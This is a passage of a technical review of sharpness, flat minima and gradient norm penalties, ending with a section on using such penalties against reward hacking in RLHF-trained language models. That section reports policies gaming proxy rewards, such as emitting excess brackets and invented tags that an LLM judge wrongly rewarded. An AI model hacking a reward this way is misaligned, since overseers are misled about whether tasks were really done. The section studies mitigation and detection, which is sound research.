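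To test the measure, they trained three small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They used 5,000 to 20,000 training images and varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They replaced the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, which approximates it near a minimum. They calculated the Kendall correlation between each measure and the generalisation gap. The correlation is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks in the same order as the gap, and 0 if it gets as many pairs wrong as right.

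| Measure on the training set | Kendall correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

Ignoring ties, the soft rank ordered 92% of pairs correctly and the largest eigenvalue 54%, hardly better than guessing. But part of the soft rank's success may come from the experiment's design, because its formula contains the weight decay coefficient, which varied between the networks and affects the gap directly. The theory also assumes that the number of examples grows while the model stays fixed, whereas large networks often have more weights than examples. Shoham and colleagues found that the measure becomes less reliable as overfitting increases.

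Rényi sharpness is another measure of the whole set of eigenvalues. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, divide each eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by the trace to give shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and define the measure as

−(1/(1 − α)) log Σ pᵢ^α

where α is a positive number other than 1 that sets how much weight the largest shares get. The measure is low when the eigenvalues are nearly equal. With α = 0.5, eigenvalues of 10 and 1 give −0.45, and eigenvalues of 6 and 6 give −0.69, so the second pair counts as flatter. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by 100 changes nothing, which is why rescaling a layer does not affect the measure.

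In tests with ResNets and a vision transformer, Rényi sharpness correlated more strongly with the generalisation gap than the Hessian trace and several other measures did. However, Zhang, Sun and Liu reported the value of α that gave the highest correlation, which favours their measure. They also tuned the radius for SAM's sharpness measure, but the trace has no parameter to tune. Even if the result holds, it doesn't support penalising λmax, because a network can have a very small λmax and a high Rényi sharpness.

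### Sharper networks with higher accuracy

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, compared training methods across ten random seeds, using the same initial weights and data order for every method within each seed. The table gives the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy is test accuracy plus the reported gap, and a higher relative flatness score means a sharper minimum.

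| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 100% | 80.2% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The baseline had the flattest minima and the lowest accuracy, and the most accurate networks had the sharpest minima. The Fisher–Rao norm, another measure that layer rescaling does not affect, also put the baseline as flattest and the most accurate networks as sharpest. Mason-Williams and colleagues did not measure λmax, so the experiment does not directly contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that SAM and GAM lower it.

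There were exceptions on TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset. SAM alone raised accuracy there from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm, from 0.48 to 0.43.

The effect of confidence on cross-entropy curvature may explain much of the pattern. The baseline networks fitted every training image and could keep growing more confident, while the augmented networks had not fitted them all. The baseline's flatness may therefore indicate overconfidence, which would also fit its poorer calibration on test data.

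Gabdullin (2025), in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, observed this kind of change within single training runs. After accuracy had stopped improving, further training kept shrinking the Hessian's eigenvalues towards zero but barely changed accuracy. The ResNet-20 weights with the lowest λmax came from epoch 1,000 and reached 55.4% accuracy on images from a different dataset, while the weights from epoch 300 reached 56.9%.

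Mason-Williams and colleagues instead attribute sharpness to the complexity of the function the network has learned. They trained small networks to separate points on two concentric circles and moved the circles closer together. All 100 networks at each distance classified the test points perfectly, but the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed. When they randomised some labels instead, the minima also became sharper, but test accuracy generally fell. Sharpness can therefore accompany either memorisation or a correct solution to a problem that needs a precise boundary.

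### What happens when training targets flatness

Correlations cannot show whether flatness causes good generalisation. Rescaling the weights in a way that preserves the network's predictions changes λmax without affecting test error. If a curvature penalty lowers test error, it must therefore lead training to a different function, which makes it hard to separate the effect of flatness from everything else that changed.

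In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found three cases for two-layer ReLU networks, depending on the data and the architecture. In the first, flatness provably implies good generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness fail to find solutions that generalise. In the third, some of the flattest networks also generalise badly, but the algorithms still find solutions that generalise. Flatness cannot fully explain this success, because equally flat networks can generalise badly.

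A method that controls λmax more directly gives a practical test. Eigen-SAM, which Luo and colleagues developed, regularly estimates the Hessian's top eigenvector and uses it to adjust SAM's uphill step. In the comparison by Zhang, Sun and Liu, it did no better than SAM on CIFAR-100:

| Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 | SGD | SAM | Eigen-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 69.12% | 70.53% | 70.51% |
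| ResNet-56 | 72.60% | 74.86% | 74.80% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 81.47% | 83.55% | 82.81% |

The first two differences between SAM and Eigen-SAM are well within the variation between runs. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method and does not report λmax, so it is only weak evidence that controlling the eigenvalue further brings no benefit.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, did the opposite and pushed networks away from flat minima. They first studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training data long before it does well on new data. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, the relative flatness score stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply around the time generalisation began.

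One set of experiments tested whether flatness was a cause of good generalisation by rewarding a high relative flatness score during training (a higher score means a sharper minimum). With the reward kept throughout training, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 stayed near 60% validation accuracy, compared with about 78% at best. A vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes reached about 38%, compared with 43%. Removing the reward partway through training let accuracy recover, and on CIFAR-10 the score fell from 2,210 to 1.9.

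For comparison, Han and colleagues added a term that stopped the network's internal representations from clustering by class. Accuracy hardly changed, so adding a term that distorts the network's geometry does not always reduce accuracy. They concluded that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation, but noted that encouraging it does not substantially improve accuracy, perhaps because SGD already finds minima that are flat enough. Even if their conclusion is right, it does not support adding a flatness penalty to ordinary training.

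Their reward also changed more than flatness. Exact relative flatness takes too much computation in large networks, so they used an upper bound for the last layer. For one example, the bound is

‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²)

where W contains the last layer's weights, h is that layer's input and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. The last factor is zero when the network is certain of one class and largest when all classes are equally likely. Rewarding a high value therefore encourages large weights and uncertain predictions, either of which could lower accuracy without any help from sharpness.

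Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, identified a further problem, which resembles the original rescaling argument. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the class scores for an example by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. Exact relative flatness does not change either, but the bound can grow without limit. For two classes with weights 1 and −1, adding 10 to both weights raises ‖W‖² from 2 to 202.

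This affects training as well as measurement. Opazo made 45 pairs of networks with matching predictions, using the shift to make the bound 100 times as large for one network in each pair as for the other. After one training step with the reward, the two networks in every pair made different predictions. In the five pairs of fully trained ResNets, some predicted probabilities differed by at least 0.99. Subtracting the average row from W before computing the bound removed almost all of the disagreement.

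The hundredfold shifts were deliberately exaggerated. In ordinary ResNet training, the unwanted part raised the bound by only 10% to 12% at the start and shrank towards zero. But rewarding a higher bound makes the unwanted part grow, so the problem can get worse during an experiment meant to test flatness.

Opazo's longer CIFAR-10 runs reproduced the main effect. Networks trained with the original reward were on average 10.6 percentage points less accurate than the controls, and gained 11.9 points after the reward ended and the optimiser settings changed as scheduled. The reward suppresses generalisation, but the experiments don't establish whether generalisation requires exact relative flatness.

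## Activation functions and optimisers that make the penalty fail (2024–2026)

A gradient norm penalty can improve one network and harm another that differs only in its activation function, the nonlinear function each unit applies to its input. With Adam as the optimiser, applying the penalty too early can also make a large network less accurate. Neither failure follows from the idea that flatter minima generalise better, so both help explain how the penalty works when it succeeds.

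### Two parts of the Hessian

The gradient of the penalty c‖∇L‖ is cHu, where H is the Hessian and u is the direction of the loss gradient. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, examined which part of H matters. For one training example, let z be the network's outputs, J the Jacobian of those outputs with respect to the weights, and Q the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then

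H = JᵀQJ + Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ

JᵀQJ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the Hessian we would get by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the current weights. With squared error or cross-entropy, it has no negative eigenvalues.

The remaining sum, which Dauphin and colleagues call the nonlinear modelling error (NME), contains the network's own second derivatives, and its eigenvalues can have either sign. Researchers often ignore the NME because it vanishes when the network fits every example exactly, since each ∂L/∂zₖ is then zero. During training, however, it is the only part of the Hessian that describes how the Jacobian changes as the weights move.

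A model with one weight shows where the activation function φ comes in. Suppose the model predicts φ(w), the correct output is 1 and the loss is ½(φ(w) − 1)². The curvature is

φ′(w)² + (φ(w) − 1)φ″(w)

The Gauss–Newton part, φ′(w)², uses only the first derivative of φ, while the NME uses the second.

### ReLU and GELU

ReLU's second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined and software sets it to zero. The NME in the one-weight model is therefore always zero in practice. In a deep fully connected network, ReLU removes every NME entry that involves two weights in the same layer, and most of the terms that involve different layers.

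GELU is a smooth function with a similar shape, defined as xΦ(x), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At w = 0 its first derivative is 0.5 and its second is about 0.80. The Gauss–Newton part of the curvature is then 0.25 and the NME is about −0.80, so the NME is larger in magnitude.

Dauphin and colleagues compared GELU and ReLU in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, averaging over five random seeds. Without a penalty, both versions of the ResNet-50 reached 76.8% test accuracy. They then added the penalty, using exact Hessian-vector products. Accuracy rose with GELU for coefficients up to 0.1 and fell with ReLU over a similar range.

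They interpolated between GELU and ReLU using xΦ(βx), which is GELU at β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows. Its second derivative is about 0.8β at zero and is large only within a distance of about 1/β from zero. Raising β therefore concentrates the same total change of slope in a narrower spike, so at a given moment most units contribute nothing to the NME and a few contribute a lot.

With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, accuracy fell as β rose, while β had no effect on ordinary SGD. At large β, accuracy was even lower than with ReLU. Rare, very large second derivatives make the update noisy, so they can do more harm than having no second derivatives.

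### Changing only the second derivative

GELU and ReLU also differ in their outputs and first derivatives, so Dauphin and colleagues isolated the second derivative. Software for computing gradients lets a programmer specify each derivative separately, and they used this to define two artificial activation functions:

- Augmented ReLU has the outputs and first derivative of ReLU, but its second derivative is a smooth bell curve centred on zero.
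- Diminished GELU has the outputs and first derivative of GELU, but its second derivative is set to zero.

These changes affect only the penalty's part of the update, so the predictions and the ordinary loss gradient stay the same at any given weights. On ImageNet with the penalty, augmented ReLU nearly matched GELU, and diminished GELU did about as badly as ReLU. This is strong evidence that the second derivative caused the difference between ReLU and GELU.

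It is less clear why the second derivative helps. Dauphin and colleagues suggest that the NME carries information about the benefit of switching units on or off. But diminished GELU also makes the computed gradient of the penalty wrong, and that error alone could lower accuracy.

Networks that solve differential equations have a similar problem, because their training objective contains derivatives of the network's output. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) shows that automatic differentiation omits the spikes in ReLU's second derivative, which makes the training gradients inaccurate. Computing the gradients by finite differences improved the results, but the loss remained very noisy as a function of the weights until ReLU was replaced with squared ReLU, whose slope has no jump.

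Still, a missing second derivative does not always cause failure. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) penalises gradients with respect to a network's inputs, and training worked with ReLU. Training failed with ELU, whose slope is continuous but not smooth, and replacing ELU with a smooth function of nearly the same shape fixed the problem.

### Why a finite step works with ReLU

SAM estimates the effect of curvature from a gradient a short distance uphill. The change in the gradient over a step of length r is

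∇L(w + ru) − ∇L(w) = ∫₀ʳ H(w + tu)u dt

This integral includes any kinks that the step crosses, even though H is zero on both sides of them.

The loss L(w) = w + max(w, 0) has slope 1 below zero and 2 above it. The gradient norm doubles as w rises past zero but is constant on either side, so a penalty computed with an exact Hessian-vector product adds nothing to the update. A finite difference of the gradient, taken with a step of 0.1 uphill from w = −0.05, crosses the kink and gives (2 − 1)/0.1 = 10, so the update includes a push away from the steeper region.

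In an ImageNet comparison with two random seeds, Dauphin and colleagues found that SAM worked about equally well with ReLU and GELU, but the exact gradient norm penalty matched SAM only with GELU. Computing the Hessian-vector product exactly therefore does not necessarily work better than SAM's approximation.

This may partly explain why Karakida and colleagues got better accuracy from a forward finite difference than from double backpropagation. But a backward difference also crosses kinks, and it did little better than double backpropagation in most of their tests. The direction of the step must therefore matter too.

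The standard version of GAM also uses exact Hessian-vector products, and it improved ResNets, which normally use ReLU, so ReLU does not rule out a benefit from these products. Dauphin and colleagues similarly qualify their own result, noting that other parts of a network's architecture also affect the NME.

### Penalising only part of the curvature

Adding small random noise to the weights during training penalises the Hessian trace. In 1995, Chris Bishop argued that one can ignore the NME when analysing training with noise, because the NME is zero at a perfect fit. Dauphin and colleagues tested this by comparing weight noise with two explicit penalties, one on the full Hessian trace and one on the Gauss–Newton trace alone.

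The Gauss–Newton trace is the same quantity as Novack and colleagues' Fisher trace penalty, which recovered most of the benefit of small batches.

The Gauss–Newton penalty consistently gave the largest gain, raising ImageNet accuracy by 1.6%. Weight noise and the full Hessian trace penalty gave little improvement. If lower curvature were all that mattered, penalising the whole trace should have worked at least as well as penalising only the Gauss–Newton part.

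Dauphin and colleagues conclude that including the NME in the update helps but minimising it is harmful. The Gauss–Newton penalty is consistent with this, because its gradient contains the NME but the penalty itself does not.

Another possible explanation is that the NME can be negative, so a network can lower its Hessian trace without becoming flatter in any useful sense. In the GELU example, the total curvature at w = 0 is −0.55, although the loss is 0.5 and the weight is far from a minimum. A trace penalty would be lower at such a point than at a minimum with low positive curvature. The result is therefore stronger evidence against minimising the trace throughout training than against flat minima.

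The trace estimates are also noisy. In a plain ReLU network, the same-layer part of the NME is zero, so the Hessian and Gauss-Newton traces are equal and penalising either should have the same average effect. Any difference would have to come from noise in the estimates, or from components such as batch normalisation that add second derivatives. Dauphin and colleagues found no difference when they estimated the Hessian trace with two random samples instead of one. But Zhang, Li and Ju raised fine-tuning accuracy by using two-sided noise, so the choice of estimator can matter.

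### When the penalty conflicts with Adam

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2024) found in *When Will Gradient Regularization Be Harmful?* that the finite-difference gradient norm penalty they had introduced in 2022 can harm vision transformers. These models normally use GELU, so the cause must be something other than ReLU's missing second derivative.

They trained three sizes of vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using either Adam or RMSProp, which also adjusts its step sizes using an average of past squared gradients. Training such networks usually starts with learning-rate warmup, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value over the first epochs.

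Without warmup, the penalty lowered test error in all 12 combinations of network, optimiser and dataset. With warmup and Adam, it raised the CIFAR-10 error of the largest network, ViT-B, from 10.83% to 12.36%. Leaving out warmup was worse, giving ViT-B an error of 16.11% even with the penalty.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the harm to the optimiser's gradient statistics. In the runs that got worse, gradients were already shrinking early in training, and the penalty made them shrink faster. Adam averages squared gradients over many steps, so if the gradients shrink quickly, the first few dominate the average and the step size depends on a small, noisy sample. This long averaging is also why Adam's implicit penalty can favour large gradients.

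To analyse this, they assumed that the gradients are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that their variance starts at v and shrinks by a factor q at each step. They approximated the optimiser's scaling factor after t steps by √(t/Σg²). Its variance is then about

(t/2v) · (1 + qᵗ)(1 − q)² / [(1 + q)(1 − qᵗ)²]

For v = 1 and t = 100, the scaling factor's variance is 0.005 if the gradients keep the same variance (q close to 1), and about 0.26 if their variance falls by 10% per step. Most of this increase occurs because the scaling factor grows as the gradients shrink. Its standard deviation rises only from about 7% to 16% of its average.

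The calculation does not fully explain the experiments. It applies equally to RMSProp, but with RMSProp and warmup the penalty lowered CIFAR-10 error for all three networks. It also contains no learning rate, so it cannot explain why the penalty helped without warmup.

### Delaying the penalty

Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of weakening the penalty during learning-rate warmup. Their update weights the gradient measured a distance r uphill from the current parameters by c/r.

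- *Radius warmup* raises r and c together from zero, keeping their ratio fixed.
- *Strength warmup* keeps r fixed and raises c from zero, so the update starts as an ordinary one.
- *Zero warmup* uses no penalty until the learning rate reaches its full value, and then applies the penalty at full strength.

The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors with Adam. Swin and CaiT are other kinds of vision transformer.

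| Test error (%) | No penalty | Constant penalty | Radius warmup | Strength warmup | Zero warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | 14.82 | 13.92 | 13.80 | 13.86 | 13.61 |
| ViT-S | 12.07 | 12.40 | 11.72 | 11.47 | 10.68 |
| ViT-B | 10.83 | 12.36 | 10.22 | 9.98 | 9.42 |
| Swin-Base | 12.26 | 11.88 | 11.44 | 11.34 | 10.90 |
| CaiT-XXS24 | 11.89 | 12.77 | 10.47 | 11.77 | 9.87 |

Zero warmup did best in all five cases, and it needs only one gradient per step during the warmup period. The paper's headline gain of up to 3% is for ViT-B over the constant penalty. The gain over no penalty was 1.4 points.

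The constant penalty sometimes helps with Adam. It lowered the error of a small Swin network on ImageNet from 23.43% to 22.34%, and zero warmup lowered it further to 21.58%.

The benefit of delaying the penalty may not depend on Adam. Agarwala and Dauphin found that SAM generally worked better late in training than early, and so did C-Flat. Delaying the penalty in SGD training would test this, because SGD, unlike Adam, does not keep an average of squared gradients.

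### Penalties with natural gradient methods

Natural gradient descent multiplies the loss gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which equals the Gauss–Newton matrix for squared error and cross-entropy. On the quadratic ½(10x² + y²), one full step reaches the minimum. Such curvature-based methods can train quickly, but Shin, Lee and colleagues found in *Sassha* that existing ones tend to reach sharper minima than SGD, so they added a term to reduce sharpness.

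Dash, Abdi and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularized Natural Gradients*, combined the natural gradient with a gradient norm penalty. In their analysis, the update is

w ← w − η(F + c‖∇L‖²I)⁻¹∇L

where F is the Fisher matrix and I is the identity matrix. The added term is a form of damping, which shortens steps most in directions where F is small. At (0.1, 0.1) on the quadratic, with η = 1 and a damping term of 1, the step covers 91% of the distance to the minimum along x but only half of it along y.

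Here the gradient norm only sets the amount of damping, which disappears as training approaches a minimum. A penalty on the gradient norm would instead add a Hessian-vector product to the loss gradient.

Dash and colleagues developed three algorithms. RING sets the damping in each layer from the size of the layer's inputs and backpropagated errors. RENG uses fixed damping and also penalises the gradient norm explicitly through double backpropagation. R-Kalman avoids inverting the Fisher matrix and estimates the weights with a Kalman filter, which updates uncertain quantities as data arrive.

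The paper also gives a theorem that the squared training error shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − η per step if the learning rate is small enough. The error can shrink more slowly than this when the damping is strong. One example is a linear model with one weight, a single training example with input 1, an initial error of 1 and c = 3. The theorem applies at η = 0.3, so the squared error should be at most 0.7 after one step. But the damped step reduces the error only to 1 − 0.3/4 = 0.925, whose square is 0.86. The problem is negligible for very small c, and the theorem concerns only training error.

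The experiments covered a vision transformer fine-tuned on five image datasets and RoBERTa, a language model, fine-tuned on eight text tasks. RING scored higher than natural gradient descent with ordinary damping on all eight text tasks, but on only one image dataset. RENG scored higher than the same baseline on seven text tasks and two image datasets. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 71.0% with the baseline, 76.5% with RING and 75.2% with RENG.

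Some of the baselines look weak. AdamW reached 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and 87.8% on CIFAR-100, even though CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and is normally much harder. The comparison with natural gradient descent is more informative, but it does not isolate the effect of the gradient norm penalty, because the methods also use different damping.

RENG and RING are a closer comparison, since only RENG differentiates the gradient norm. RENG scored higher on six of the 13 datasets, RING on six, and they tied on one. These results provide little evidence that the explicit penalty adds anything to well-chosen damping.

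## Gradient norm penalties against reward hacking in language models (2025–2026)

In supervised learning, a gradient norm penalty is meant to lower error on data outside a finite training set. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies the penalty to a different problem, a reward that fails to measure what developers want. In it, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that language models often exploit such a reward at sharp maxima, so training towards flat maxima should keep the reward accurate.

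### Reward hacking and the distance penalty

In reinforcement learning, a language model (the "policy") answers prompts, a reward function scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want. It can come from a reward model trained on human preferences, a rule that checks the final answer, or a second language model acting as judge.

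Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy reward without doing what the proxy was meant to measure. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) formally defines a proxy as hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In one experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), training raised the share of answers that an automatic checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

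The usual remedy is a penalty on the policy's distance from a reference model, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training maximises the expected reward R minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref · e^(R/β)

where π_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model.

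Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and a rejected answer otherwise. With a reward of 1 for accepted answers and β = 0.5, these shares become 62%, 21% and 17%. The wrong answer becomes twice as common but is still a third as common as the correct one. At the optimum, the penalty preserves the reference model's mix of equally rewarded answers, a property that *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses as a baseline. A reward model that scored the wrong answer one point above the correct one would multiply the wrong answer's relative odds by e² ≈ 7.4.

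*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) also gives a theoretical argument for such penalties, showing that a policy trained with a regulariser of this general kind is optimal against a worst-case version of the reward. But the KL penalty limits how much the policy can learn, and some developers have dropped it for rule-based rewards.

### From flat maxima to accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues prove their result for a simpler policy than a language model. The policy's action is a vector of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a fixed spread and a mean that depends on the weights.

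The argument starts from the claim that a gradient norm penalty leads to a flat maximum, where small weight changes barely lower the expected proxy reward. This claim rests on earlier work, including Zhao and colleagues' Lipschitz argument, which does not establish flatness over a region.

If changes to the weights can shift the mean action in every direction, an expected reward that is flat around the current weights must also be flat around the mean action. If the proxy's slope also changes at a limited rate, the policy will rarely produce a "sharp pair", meaning two actions within distance δ of each other whose proxy rewards differ by more than K.

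Finally, they assume that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Across a sharp pair it can differ by at most Lδ, so if K > Lδ, the proxy must be exaggerating the difference. Reward models usually turn a difference in reward into a probability of preference with the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The resulting cross-entropy loss on preference pairs exceeds the lowest possible value by at least

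2[σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² · P

where P is the probability of drawing a sharp pair. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013.

This is a lower bound on the error, so removing sharp pairs takes away one source of error without guaranteeing an accurate reward. A proxy that gives every answer the same score is flat everywhere, so it has no sharp pairs, but it cannot rank answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could favour flat but incorrect maxima, and even cause reward hacking there, though they did not observe this.

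The middle step also has a gap. Suppose the mean action moves 10 times as far as the weights in one direction and 0.1 times as far in another. Flatness within a distance E in weight space then guarantees flatness only within about 0.1E in action space, but the published bound on this radius uses the larger factor.

Applying the theory to text also requires a way to measure the distance between answers. In arithmetic, one changed digit can make a correct answer wrong, so the assumption that the true reward varies smoothly is hard to defend, as the paper concedes.

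### The update rule and reused answers

Let J be the expected proxy reward. The aim is to maximise J minus a multiple of ‖∇J‖², using the forward finite difference that Karakida and colleagues studied. If g₁ is the gradient of the training loss (the negative of the reward objective) at the current weights φ, and g₂ is the gradient at φ + εg₁, the optimiser receives

g₁ + (γ/ε)(g₂ − g₁)

where γ sets the penalty's strength and ε = 0.001 sets the step size. Ackermann and colleagues move only the transformer blocks, not the embedding or output layers, and compute both gradients from the same answers and rewards. In the mathematics experiments γ equals ε, so the update is simply g₂, which is SAM without division by the gradient norm. The second gradient takes little extra time, because generating answers takes most of it. In one set-up, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty lengthened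 the weight update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

Reusing the answers saves time, but it changes what the algorithm penalises. Take a policy with one weight φ that gives a hacked answer with probability p = σ(φ) and an honest one otherwise, with proxy rewards of 1 and 0. Then J = p, and its slope p(1 − p) changes with φ. Training on a fixed set of answers instead uses the advantages, the rewards minus their average, which are 1 − p and −p. At any new weight with hacking probability p′, the slope of the fixed-answer objective is

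p(1 − p)(1 − p′) + (1 − p)p · p′ = p(1 − p)

This does not depend on p′, so g₂ equals g₁ and the penalty has no effect. In a real network, the output scores still depend nonlinearly on the weights. For one-token answers, the curvature from this nonlinearity is the only part of the Hessian left, which Dauphin and colleagues call the nonlinear modelling error. The algorithm therefore does not penalise the gradient norm of J, which the theory is about.

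Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts, and compared reusing answers with two ways of accounting for the change in the policy's answers. Across four penalty strengths, the best win rate against reference summaries was 58.4% with reused answers, 54.6% with reweighted answers and 53.0% with new ones. They attribute the poor result with new answers to a noisier gradient. They ran each setting with only one random seed, but the results show no benefit from following the theory more closely.

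### Experiments with reward models

Before testing the explicit penalty, Ackermann and colleagues studied reference resets, which regularly replace the reference model with the current policy. They interpret the resets as a way to use the implicit gradient norm penalty in ordinary training. In the summarisation task, they used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure the proxy's accuracy throughout training.

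After each reset, the gradient norm first rose and then fell once the reward had levelled off. The proxy's loss on the policy's own answers and the sharpness (measured as the largest drop in reward over 32 random weight changes) fell at the same time. These measurements support the proposed link, but all three could have fallen simply because the policy was converging.

Resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate to 78.1%, compared with 62.2% under a tuned, fixed KL penalty, and improved two of the other three models. In theory, the optimal policy after k resets is the same as with a single KL penalty of strength β/k, but weaker or gradually declining penalties did not match the resets, so the results depended on the path of training.

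A Qwen 2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights showed a stronger effect with the explicit penalty. The proxy reward model's loss fell below its starting value, which did not happen with the KL penalty or resets. The reward model was fixed, so the policy must have moved towards answers that the reward model ranked more accurately.

The main comparison used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences for training the reward models and also judged the final answers.

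| Win rate against reference answers | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient norm penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty. They repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5B model, and the gradient norm penalty beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. In the run with the most accurate reward model, resets scored 42.4% and the gradient norm penalty scored 40.2%.

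The summarisation results are less favourable. On Pythia 1B, the best result for the explicit penalty was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. These figures come from separate experiments, which may differ in other settings, but they count against the paper's suggestion that the explicit penalty could completely replace the KL penalty.

### Experiments with mathematical answers

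Ackermann and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A rule or a 1.5B language model judged correctness, and the judge had access to the right answer.

| Test accuracy on GSM8K | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
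| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient norm penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The judge experiments are the clearest test against reward hacking. Without a penalty, the 0.5B policy produced excess brackets and invented tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded. The judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy peaked early, and the gradient norm increased when hacking began. The gradient norm penalty largely prevented the hacking. It also outperformed the KL penalty by 12 to 17 points, though Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the KL penalty's strength for these tasks.

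The rule-based reward gave a policy up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for formatting. Training with the gradient norm penalty led to higher accuracy but slightly worse formatting. Ackermann and colleagues consider it a kind of reward hacking when a policy focuses too much on the formatting reward, which is easier to earn.

A further experiment tested the penalty on MATH, a harder set of problems. The penalty raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without the penalty and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. The decline without the penalty could be an ordinary failure to generalise rather than the result of a faulty reward, because the rule checked the answers directly.

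### What a small gradient norm means for a policy

A policy generates its own training answers, so its training data change with its weights, unlike a supervised training set. As the policy settles on one kind of answer, the gradient can vanish whether that answer is right or wrong. In the two-answer example, the slope of J is 0.25 when the policy hacks half the time and about 0.01 when it hacks 99% of the time.

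Sampling strengthens this effect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. A prompt contributes no gradient if all its answers receive the same reward. With eight answers per prompt, a policy that hacks 99% of the time would hack in all eight answers for 92% of prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, therefore treats a collapse in the spread of rewards as a warning sign, along with spikes in the gradient norm.

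Some earlier arguments for flatness still apply. A penalty can change the path of training or make sharp optima unstable for any smooth objective, though noisy gradients complicate the analysis. The generalisation bounds compare training prompts with new prompts under the same reward, so they don't measure whether that reward is accurate. A policy that hacks equally well on both sets of prompts has no generalisation gap. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a finding that rewarding randomness in the policy smooths the loss and reduces the number of local optima, but this does not make a faulty reward accurate either.

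Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, computed the gradient of each answer's log-probability and found no clear difference in norm between hacked and honest answers. In a mathematics task, the average norms were 0.23 for hacked and 0.24 for honest answers at one checkpoint, and 0.27 and 0.22 at a later one. The gradients' directions were much more informative, and grouping answers by direction detected hacking better than a language model reading the reasoning. This suggests that the norm cannot identify individual hacked answers, but it does not refute Ackermann and colleagues, who measured the norm for the whole policy update.

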